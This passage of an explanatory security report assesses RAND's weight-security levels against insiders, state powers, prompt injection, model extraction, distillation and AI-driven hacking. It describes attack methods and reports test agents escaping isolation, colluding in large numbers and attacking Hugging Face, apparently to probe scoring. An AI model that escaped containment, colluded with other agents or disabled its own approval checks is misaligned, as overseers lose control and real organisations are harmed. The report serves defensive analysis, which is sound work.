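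Prosecutors said Ding discussed a job as chief technology officer with one Chinese start-up and then founded another. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document he circulated, which mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While he was in China promoting the company, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was in the office.

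The case has changed several times since the verdict:

- **January 2026:** A jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, as described in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.
- **20 August:** A judge threw out part of the conviction (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026)). The espionage counts fell because the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that this would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret counts stood.
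- **1 September:** The judge sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison.
- **October:** The US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, as reported by Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing.

As the convictions now stand, Ding was an insider pursuing his own business, which places the case in OC3. It is weak evidence about how a state recruits people inside an AI company. But it shows how long an insider can remain in place, since Ding was still at Google in December 2023, 19 months after prosecutors say the theft began.

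According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted material into the notes app on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. This method works for documents but not for terabytes of weights. An insider stealing weights would have to move far more data or get around the limits on copying, so SL3's restricted interfaces would make weight theft much harder than the copying described in the indictment.

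The judge went above the standard range of zero to six months, but the sentence was still less than a year, which may also weaken SL3's advice to warn employees of severe consequences.

### North Korean workers under false names

North Korea has placed thousands of its citizens in remote technology jobs, mainly to earn money for the government. A United Nations panel estimated in 2024 that these workers brought in $250 million to $600 million a year. They apply with stolen or invented identities. Helpers in the target country often receive the company laptops and keep them switched on so that the workers seem to be logging in locally.

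In July 2025, a US court sentenced one helper, Christina Chapman, to eight and a half years in prison. The Department of Justice said her scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 US companies and earned more than $17 million. A month earlier, the department described another scheme that had placed workers at more than 100 US companies. Its workers also got into the files of a defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment and took data covered by US arms export rules.

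Ordinary hiring checks can miss these workers. In 2024, KnowBe4, a security training company, hired one after four video interviews and a background check. The check came back clean because he was using a real American's identity. The company caught him only when his laptop started loading malware, before he had reached any company data.

RAND's score of 3 for candidate placement by an OC4 attacker looks reasonable, perhaps even low, if the aim is only to get someone hired. But most of these workers hold ordinary remote jobs, and getting one into a small team that handles weights would be much harder. A company can make it harder still by checking identity documents in person and allowing access to the weights only on site.

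These workers can also extort their employers. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied companies' code to personal accounts and demanded money after their employers discovered them. So even a worker who took the job only for the salary could later threaten to publish the company's secrets.

### Outsiders with permission

When a company shares its weights, the recipient has nothing to break into. The usual alarms may stay silent because the access is legitimate.

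| Who has permission | What they may get | RAND's main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting partners | A running copy of the model | SL3: no third-party service can access the weights. SL4: hardware that hides the weights from the host |
| Customers running the model on their own premises | A full copy | SL5: secure modules that never release the weights |
| Evaluators and contractors | Use of the model, sometimes internal systems | SL3: suppliers match the company's own security. SL4: no third-party access to weights |
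| Investors and acquirers | Influence, or ownership | SL4: thorough vetting |
| States with legal powers | Whatever the law reaches | No specific measure |

A company that hosts a model may also have contractual rights to it. Under terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's models, including the weights, until 2032. A spy could look for a willing employee at either company, so the developer's own insider-threat programme covers only some of the people the spy might recruit.

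Customers who run a model themselves are a greater risk because they hold a copy. Both leaks RAND had counted by 2024 involved weights the developer had shared. Meta gave Llama to approved researchers, and within about a week someone posted a download link on a public forum. Mistral's chief executive said an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked a Mistral model. The leaked copy carried a watermark, which can help trace a leak after it happens.

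RAND's list has no separate entry for cases like Meta's and Mistral's, where the company gave access to people it trusted. Its vector for approved access assumes that leaders cooperate with the attacker. RAND counts customers' premises among the environments that need protection, but it is hard to see how a company could put an ordinary copy of the weights there at SL4, which bars third parties from ever having access to them.

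Outside evaluators usually only need to query a model. Some researchers, including Stephen Casper and his colleagues in a 2024 paper, argue that rigorous audits also require access to a model's internals. A developer could provide both kinds of access by having evaluators work at its site through a restricted interface, but this would give the developer more control over people who are supposed to be independent.

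### How outsiders reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for public release because of its hacking ability. Members of a private online chat group gained access to it on 7 April, the day of the announcement.

One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic and had valid access to the contractor's systems. According to Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, the group then guessed where the model was, partly from details of Anthropic's past practices that had leaked from Mercor, the AI training company. The leak helped them find Mythos even though it contained no weights and no password to the model.

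The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the model for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and that a source said they could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) adds that they avoided cybersecurity tasks to reduce the risk of detection. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment.

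The group could send the model questions and read its answers, but it did not get the weights. The model still ran on servers that someone else controlled, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access, which it couldn't have done with a stolen copy. RAND left misuse through ordinary customer access out of its scope, so the case counts as a step towards theft only if the access could have led to the weights.

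The Mythos incident is still a warning about contractors. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* described the lesson as the danger of restricting models through vendors' environments instead of technical controls. A hidden address protects a model only until someone guesses it. Checking each user's identity at the model itself would have helped more, as would limiting the contractor's access to what the job required.

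### Investors and acquirers

A large investor can ask for meetings, technical briefings or a seat on the board. RAND scores organizational leverage 1 for criminals, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. The budgets in the attacker classes may understate what a state can do, because a state that invests $500 million in a developer can sell the shares later, perhaps at a profit.

Developers don't always choose their investors. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy managers had to sell its stake in Anthropic. In 2024, a company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund agreed to buy about $500 million of the shares. CNBC reported that Anthropic had refused, on national security grounds, to allow a sale to Saudi Arabia. The shares carried no voting rights, which limits an owner's influence but doesn't prevent informal pressure.

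For SL4, RAND recommends using the guidelines on foreign ownership, control or influence that the US government wrote for companies that do classified work. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can also review foreign takeovers and some smaller stakes that give access to sensitive technical information.

A company that acquires an AI developer owns its weights once the purchase is complete. Some deals transfer a model without a takeover. In 2024, Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to the AI company Inflection's models, and hired most of its staff. Britain's competition regulator treated the deal as a merger and cleared it, but regulators don't assess in a competition review whether the new holder can keep the weights safe.

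### What states can demand

| Law | Whom it binds | What it could reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: National Intelligence Law (2017), Data Security Law (2021) | Organizations and citizens | Weights and other data held in China, and help from staff | Requests must be lawful, but no court has to approve them first |
| US: CLOUD Act (2018) | Cloud and communications providers under US jurisdiction | Customers' stored files, even on servers abroad | Needs a warrant or other legal order; doesn't force providers to be able to decrypt |
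| US: Defense Production Act, as used in 2023 | Developers of the largest models | Reports on who holds the weights and how the company protects them | Covered information about the weights, not the weights; President Trump revoked the order in 2025 |
| UK: Investigatory Powers Act (2016) | Communications services, including some that store data | Could make a service remove encryption it has applied | A minister and a judicial commissioner must approve |
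| EU: AI Act (2024) | Providers of general-purpose models | Access for evaluation, possibly including source code | Only for checking compliance |

China's laws are the broadest because they impose a general duty to cooperate with intelligence work. The Chinese government denies making companies spy abroad, and some legal scholars think critics overstate what this vaguely worded duty requires. But a developer with weights or staff in China would have little chance of challenging a request in an independent court.

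The American and British laws have clearer procedures but can reach further than a customer expects. A European developer that stores its weights with an American cloud provider may come under the CLOUD Act even if the servers are in Europe. If the developer holds the only decryption keys, the provider can hand over only encrypted files. A state might respond by ordering a company to provide access to encrypted data, as the British government reportedly did under its law with Apple's encrypted backups. After that order, in early 2025, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users.

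No government is publicly known to have used any of these laws to obtain a frontier model's weights, so the table's entries on weights are interpretations of the laws' scope.

### When the attacker is the company's own government

RAND's scores for state attackers mostly assume the state is foreign, so they understate the risk to a company whose own government uses its power against it. A foreign state might need years to place an agent, while the company's own government can send officials with an order, detain employees or cut off the building's electricity.

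A government that seizes a data centre on its own territory doesn't face the retaliation that would deter a foreign army. It can also obtain approved access more easily, since executives may have no lawful way to refuse and may not be free to tell anyone. RAND's SL4 advice to report suspicious access to the FBI is of little use if the FBI is requesting that access.

Governments can also use such powers to restrict a model instead of taking it. In June 2026, a US export order shut down some versions of Mythos. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that early testers including Cisco and the security company Dragos kept their preview access, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost access. The order concerned who could use the model, not who held the weights, but it shows that a developer's own government can change access faster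 than most attackers could.

Higher security levels don't solve this problem and may add to it. RAND thinks a company will probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5, including advice on which hardware suppliers to trust. Accepting this help protects the company better against foreign states but makes it more dependent on its own government.

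## Which routes exist only because the target is an AI model?

An AI company can screen its staff and vet its investors, but it still has to answer questions from strangers, because that is its business. Every answer depends on the weights, and some models also act on the text they receive. RAND lists five AI-specific vectors. One of them, a poisoned component, arrives through a supplier. The other four score as follows, with defences beginning at the first score above 1:

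| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the machine-learning stack | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL2 |
| Prompt-triggered code execution | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | SL1 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Model distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | SL3 |

### Flaws in the software that runs models

Engineers train and run models on specialized software and hardware called the machine-learning stack. RAND considers it less secure than the infrastructure most software engineers are used to. Teams build it quickly and include unaudited outside code. Popular platforms such as PyTorch and CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, are so flexible and depend on so many other packages that RAND thinks they are unlikely to be secure. In 2024, researchers were still frequently reporting serious flaws in the drivers for AI chips, and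 RAND found no public programme that paid people to look for them.

The software that answers customers' requests is especially exposed because it takes input from outsiders and has the weights in memory. An attacker who takes over the server running the model may only have to get the weights out, while one who breaks into an employee's laptop usually has several steps left.

In August 2025, Wiz described a set of flaws in Nvidia's Triton Inference Server, which companies use to run models. An attacker without a password could combine them:

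1. The attacker sends an oversized request. The server's error message includes the name of a private area of its memory.
2. The attacker gives that name to a feature that lets customers share memory with the server. The server doesn't check whether the area belongs to the customer.
3. The attacker can now read and change the private memory, and can use this to take control of the server.

Wiz gave theft of the models on the server as one possible result. Nvidia had a fix ready when Wiz published its findings.

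Three months later, another security company, Oligo, reported that several programs for running models contained the same unsafe code, in some cases because developers had copied it from one project to another. The programs included software from Meta and Nvidia and the open-source project vLLM. The code accepted data in pickle, a Python format that can run commands when a program opens it. A company that used two of these programs as separate layers of defence would have had the same flaw in both.

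RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass the strict software review it recommends at SL4. A company would have to put great effort into securing them or build its own. Until then, the company's best protection is probably to keep the servers that hold the weights away from untrusted input and the open internet.

### How text becomes a command

A language model receives its owner's instructions, the user's question and any document it has to process as one sequence of tokens. Developers train models to give the owner's instructions priority, but the design doesn't guarantee this. Putting hostile instructions into a model's input is called prompt injection. If another program runs what the model writes, an attacker may be able to use prompt injection to control the commands that program runs.

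One of RAND's two examples is MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn maths questions into Python code and run it. An attacker wrote a question that made the model produce code to read the application's environment variables, settings that often include secret keys. The attack didn't require a conventional programming error, because the application was designed to run the model's code.

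The attacker had to type that question into MathGPT. An agent with tools also processes web pages, emails and other people's code, so an attacker can hide instructions in any of these without contacting the company. The agent may be able to edit files and run commands with its user's permissions.

A flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, let attackers run commands on a developer's computer by hiding instructions in a piece of code. Copilot normally asked the user before running a command, but it could edit files in the user's project without asking, including the file that held its own settings. The hidden instructions could therefore get Copilot to switch off the approval step and then run the attacker's commands. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2025 after the security researcher Johann Rehberger and others reported it.

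If an AI company's researchers use such agents, this weakness exists inside the company's own network, where the attacker is closer to the weights than in a customer application. RAND's scores predate most of these tools, so the score of 2 for an amateur attacker may now be too low.

RAND leaves out prompt injection that doesn't lead to code execution, since it is less likely to be part of a theft. The distinction is harder to draw for agents, because someone who gets an agent to attach a file of passwords to an email has run no new code but has gained something useful for reaching the weights. A security team should probably count both kinds of prompt injection.

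If a filter for hostile text stops 99% of injections and an attacker tries 100 different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Limiting what the agent can access is more dependable because it still works after the filter has failed.

### How answers reveal part of the weights

Model extraction means working out a model's weights from its answers. RAND's experts rated this anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible. The best evidence comes from *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in which Nicholas Carlini, Daniel Paleka and colleagues recovered the last layer of some of OpenAI's models through the interface ordinary customers used.

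To choose the next token, a model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The last layer is a table of weights that turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while the hidden state has only a few thousand numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently.

Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, x and y. Its last layer gives token A the score x, B the score y, C the score x + y, and D the score 2x − y. Three questions might produce these results:

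| Question | Hidden state (secret) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An attacker who sees only the scores can notice that the third row equals the first row plus twice the second. For token C, 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Every later answer will also be a mixture of the first two rows, so the hidden state must contain two numbers. If the four scores could vary freely, the attacker would need four rows before every later one was a mixture of those already collected. With a real model, the attacker collects thousands of answers until new ones add only rounding error. The number of answers needed to reach that point is the size of the hidden state.

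The attacker can use the same rows to recover a table equivalent to the real last layer, but not necessarily the same numbers. The attacker can't tell whether the toy model works with x and y or with, say, x + y and x − y, because a suitably adjusted table would give the same scores.

OpenAI's interface showed customers only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, but it let them add a bonus to any token's score. Carlini and colleagues gave large bonuses to a few tokens at a time, pushing those tokens to the top of the list. They then read off the probabilities, corrected for the bonus, and repeated this until they had covered the whole vocabulary.

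"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the last layers of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 and found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. The attack also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the paper doesn't publish. The paper estimates that recovering that model's last layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response. The attack depended on customers being able to add a bonus to a token's score and see the resulting probabilities, so OpenAI stopped the bonus from affecting the probabilities that customers saw.

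OC1 and OC2 attackers can afford these prices, but RAND's score of 1 for them is still reasonable because the last layer is such a small part of a model. With a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the layer has about 410 million weights, or 0.04% of a trillion-weight model, and a thief can't run the model with that. RAND suggests that a quarter of some models' weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities, but a quarter of a trillion-weight model is about 600 times the size of this last layer.

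Later work has recovered more about the last layer but not the layers behind it. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Matthew Finlayson, Xiang Ren and Swabha Swayamdipta estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo has a hidden size of about 4,096. They also showed that outsiders can use the pattern in the scores as a signature to tell when a company has changed its model.

The method stops at the last layer because earlier layers include nonlinear steps, so the model's outputs are not simple mixtures of those layers' values. Researchers have published ways to recover all the weights of much smaller and simpler networks, with up to roughly a million weights. No one has publicly done this to a commercial language model.

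### How distillation copies abilities without the weights

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without working out its individual weights. The copier sends the target model many prompts, records the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The new model can have a different design and size, and its weights won't match the original's. It learns the behaviour that the prompts brought out, so someone who asks only coding questions will mostly copy coding ability.

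A new model learns more from worked reasoning than from a bare answer. A solution to a maths problem that shows 30 steps gives it 30 things to learn from, while the final number gives it one. Copiers therefore try to get at a model's reasoning, and some companies hide it. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), some people sending prompts to Anthropic's Claude claimed to be in a debugging session and asked for the earlier reasoning word for word. Anthropic now has its models summarize their reasoning before they answer.

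The queries are cheap compared with training. At an illustrative price of $15 per million tokens, five billion tokens would cost $75,000. A syndicate could easily afford that, but it would also need chips and engineers to train a model on the responses.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names six companies that, in the agencies' account, have taken billions of tokens from American models in millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) gives the details for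 Z.AI.

| Company | When | What the agencies say it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Reasoning, writing, legal work and agent functions for its R1 and V3 models |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Software engineering and maths for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Software engineering, customer service and image creation for its AI models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning and software engineering for its M2 model |
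| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Coding and agent functions for its Step 4 model |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Reasoning, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

The companies reportedly spread their requests across the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, and aggregators that sell access to many models and automatically hide details about the user. They also used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that disguise a request's country of origin. Some bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. If a provider blocked one route, software moved the requests to another. Tom's Hardware adds a method that is even harder to stop, buying logs of conversations that legitimate users have had with American models.

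The evidence for some of these claims is weaker than the agencies' wording suggests. They say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. R1 came out in early 2025. Later updates to R1 and V3 might explain some of this, but the dates as given can't all be right. The agencies' list for Moonshot AI also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use.

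The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy but do not say how much of any model's ability came from it. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek did state in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

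CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusation a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI, and that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called such claims unfounded. According to Tom's Hardware, China also promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations to hold back China's AI industry.

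### Whether distillation counts as stealing the weights

RAND includes mimicry in its scope and describes a distilled model as a functional equivalent of the weights. The argument for including it is that the original developer can't monitor the copy, limit its use or withdraw it, so much of the harm is the same as if someone had stolen the file.

A stolen weight file contains everything the model learned, including abilities that the company trained it not to show, which further training may bring back. Distillation through a public interface copies mostly what the company lets customers see. If a model refuses to help with a weapon, the copy learns little about weapons from those refusals. General skills such as coding and reasoning do transfer, though, and someone can use them for harm once the copy runs without the original's safeguards.

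Whether distillation is illegal or wrong is also less settled than it is for stealing a file. Distillation is a standard technique, and the agencies object to its scale, the evasion and the breach of terms of use. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that crosses "the line into IP theft", which implies that some distillation doesn't. Tom's Hardware notes that critics could accuse American companies of building their own models on pirated books and scraped articles.

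Most of the measures in the five levels protect the file of weights, but someone with only a customer's access can copy the model through distillation. A company that claims to have reached a given level should therefore state separately how it handles distillation.

### Why the ratings are uncertain

The experts understandably agreed that these ratings were uncertain. RAND had few real cases to work from because the field was new, and it warned that the shortage was no reason to feel safe, since new infrastructure is probably more vulnerable. For extraction and distillation, the experts also lacked a theory of how much a given number of answers reveals about the model, and they didn't have decades of experience to draw on as they did with phishing.

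What counts as success is also unclear. A copy that matches the original on coding but not on biology might count as a theft, a partial theft or a competing product. If the agencies are right about even half of the six companies, the score of 2 for OC3 looks low for copying useful abilities, though it may still be right for producing a full equivalent of a frontier model.

### Which defences belong to which level

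RAND puts defences for the model's own interface at four levels:

| Level | Measures |
|---|---|
| SL2 | A secret text placed before each customer's prompt and changed occasionally; training on known hostile prompts |
| SL3 | A separate component that blocks hostile inputs; a limit on queries per credential; blocking of queries that look like extraction or distillation |
| SL4 | A separate check for hostile outputs; small random changes to outputs |
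| SL5 | Answers that take a constant time to compute |

It considers these less reliable than most of its other measures. For example, adding a small random change to the reported probabilities makes the last-layer attack harder but does little against distillation, because a model can still learn from slightly altered answers.

Limits on each account give little protection when accounts are easy to create. RAND estimates that even a limit of 100 tokens per second would probably mean months of queries to get all the weights. The real time could be much longer. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so one account would need about 150 years to receive a terabyte at that rate. With 24,000 accounts, the same calculation gives less than three days, though no known method comes anywhere near this theoretical speed.

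Distillation campaigns can use thousands of accounts. CNN reported that, according to Anthropic, three Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a keen legitimate user might also reach. At SL3, RAND recommends looking for unusual patterns across all users as well as within each account. Help Net Security lists warning signs, including round-the-clock use without idle periods and new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately.

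The agencies also suggest giving suspected copiers subtly worse answers, or moving them to a weaker model without telling them. This spoils the data the copier collects, but it also affects honest customers flagged by mistake. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, 24,000 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 21,600 fraudulent accounts and almost 100,000 honest ones, so about four in five flagged accounts would be honest.

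Better detection requires information that no single company has, because people copying a model split their requests among providers. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore want model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see. RAND's security levels don't require this, since they cover what one company can do by itself.

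## Does AI that can hack lower the class of attacker needed?

RAND defines its classes of attacker by the resources behind an operation, such as $10,000 for a lone professional (OC2) or $1 million for a criminal syndicate (OC3). AI that does skilled hacking work cheaply lets an attacker do more with the same budget. The definitions stay the same, but the feasibility scores for the lower classes should rise, and some defences should start at lower security levels.

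RAND expected new insights and infrastructure to make existing attacks more accessible after 2024, but the scores don't allow for this.

### What a shift of one class would change

Suppose AI gave a lone professional a syndicate's chances on the 15 vectors in the four categories of ordinary digital attack. The number of vectors likely to succeed (a score of 4 or 5) would rise from two to five. Another five would rise from 1 to 2, so defences against them would move from SL3 to SL2:

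- zero-days at scale
- encryption or authentication flaws
- code flaws in the access system
- theft of the secret material behind a protocol
- less secure alternative logins

RAND's rule would miss other changes. The OC2 score for single zero-days would rise from 2 to 4, which means a much higher chance of success, but defences against them already begin at SL2. The rule doesn't show how much stronger those defences would need to be. A company that met SL2 in 2024 could also have since fallen below it without changing anything, because RAND defines each level by the attackers it can stop.

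This example probably overstates the effect of AI because the OC3 scores include insiders, whose valid accounts a model can't supply.

### Tests on simulated networks

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, has models attack simulated company networks that it builds. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes one called The Last Ones, where the attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them.

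| Simulated network | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are small, weakly defended networks, and the models started with access already. They faced no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. The results therefore show that a model can complete a long attack, but not that it could do so unnoticed.

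AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder target, which imitates a company with sensitive commercial research and has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Starting without login credentials, the models had to obtain the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research network's main administrator. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

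Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median run for GPT-6.2 Astra as 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. It also lists several conditions that made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to alerts.
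- A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off.
- A router error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence about this one network. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve only about 5% of the time. RAND counts partial progress as success, so getting the administrator's password hash would probably qualify. But a real network might be harder to attack, and one terabyte of weights is more than 60 billion times the size of the 16-byte hash.

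Every class of attacker could afford several runs. An amateur's $1,000 would pay for five runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost, and a lone professional's $10,000 would pay for 59. Each of RAND's scores is for a single operation, which could include all 59 runs. If each run had only a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 70%, or lower if the runs tended to fail for the same reason.

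The models also worked without human help, so the results are most relevant to OC1. An amateur with an unrestricted model would need very little skill for this part of the attack, but would still have to get into the network and avoid being caught.

### How quickly the models are improving

AISI also gives models shorter tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a single system, and measures each task's length by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with an 80% success rate was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Task length would almost triple in a year at the first rate and grow nearly sixfold at the second.

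Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a faster trend or a one-off jump, partly because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. It also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. Results under this limit understate what an attacker with more money could do, since the median Zero Energy run for GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens.

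### OpenAI's Critical rating

In September 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cybersecurity level, the highest in its safety framework. MindFort's *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity* summarizes this as meaning that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and develop new exploits for many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one assessment Astra built a working exploit against a hardened operating system kernel, the core of the system, within 12 hours. That is far quicker than the 22-day median for human developers in Ablon and Bogart's study, but OpenAI's figure is for a single success rather than a typical case.

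Outside testing by Irregular supports part of OpenAI's rating. Dan Lahav, a co-author of the RAND report, worked at Irregular when it was called Pattern Labs. Socket reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Astra's average success at evading detection was 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%. That lack of progress may matter more than the improvement in finding flaws for a theft that has to stay hidden while terabytes are copied out.

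OpenAI's "well-protected" and Irregular's "fully hardened" may describe different defences. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that companies agree little on what counts as best practice in security. Most of the companies' thresholds concern whether a model lets unskilled people carry out sophisticated attacks or can run a whole attack by itself. They generally don't cover how much a model helps skilled, well-funded attackers, so they help little in re-rating OC4 and OC5.

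### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organizations, succeeding in a small number of cases. The operators avoided Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be security testers. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for only a few decisions. It also reported that Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its results.

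If the estimate is right, the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. Some outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail to check its account. The attackers were probably in OC4 already, so the campaign shows how a strong attacker can save labour, but not that a weak attacker can do what a state does.

No human carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability when some of them broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scoring worked.

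The target was a real company, so this attack is better evidence that AI agents can get past working defences than a test on a simulated network would be. But it is hard to place on RAND's scale. Seven hundred agents are not equivalent to 700 professionals, and the classes assume that a person or organization has decided to attack, so they also leave out a model that steals its own weights.

By autumn 2026, attackers were using AI tools that anyone could download. The European Commission confirmed that an attack detected on 22 October had misused a publicly available AI tool. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) cites a Politico report that the tool was ARTEX, a program that finds weaknesses in computer systems. ARTEX's original page disappeared in October after reports of misuse, but copies remain available. Infosecurity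 Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, various attackers had used ARTEX against organizations around the world since at least August.

Canada and Britain reported AI-assisted attacks on government systems too. According to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026), the Canadian government said many of the techniques and flaws were well known and AI helped attackers find and use them faster. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that Britain's NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of that increase could come from organizations looking harder for signs of AI.

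None of the three governments has named its attackers, so these cases can't show whether people who would once have been OC1 or OC2 are now doing the work of OC3. That is plausible, because ARTEX is freely available.

### Which scores should rise most

No one has published an updated version of RAND's table, so the estimates below are inferences from the tests and attacks so far. They cover the scores for OC1 to OC3.

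| Category | Likely rise | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Large | Models can find new flaws and write exploits |
| Compromising credentials | Large | Models can write convincing messages and expand access inside a network |
| Undermining access control | Moderate | Code flaws become easier to find, but strong encryption is still hard to break |
| Bypassing the main security system | Moderate | Searching for stray copies and old logins becomes cheap, but the company must have left some |
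| AI-specific vectors | Mixed | Large for flaws in the machine-learning stack, small for model extraction |
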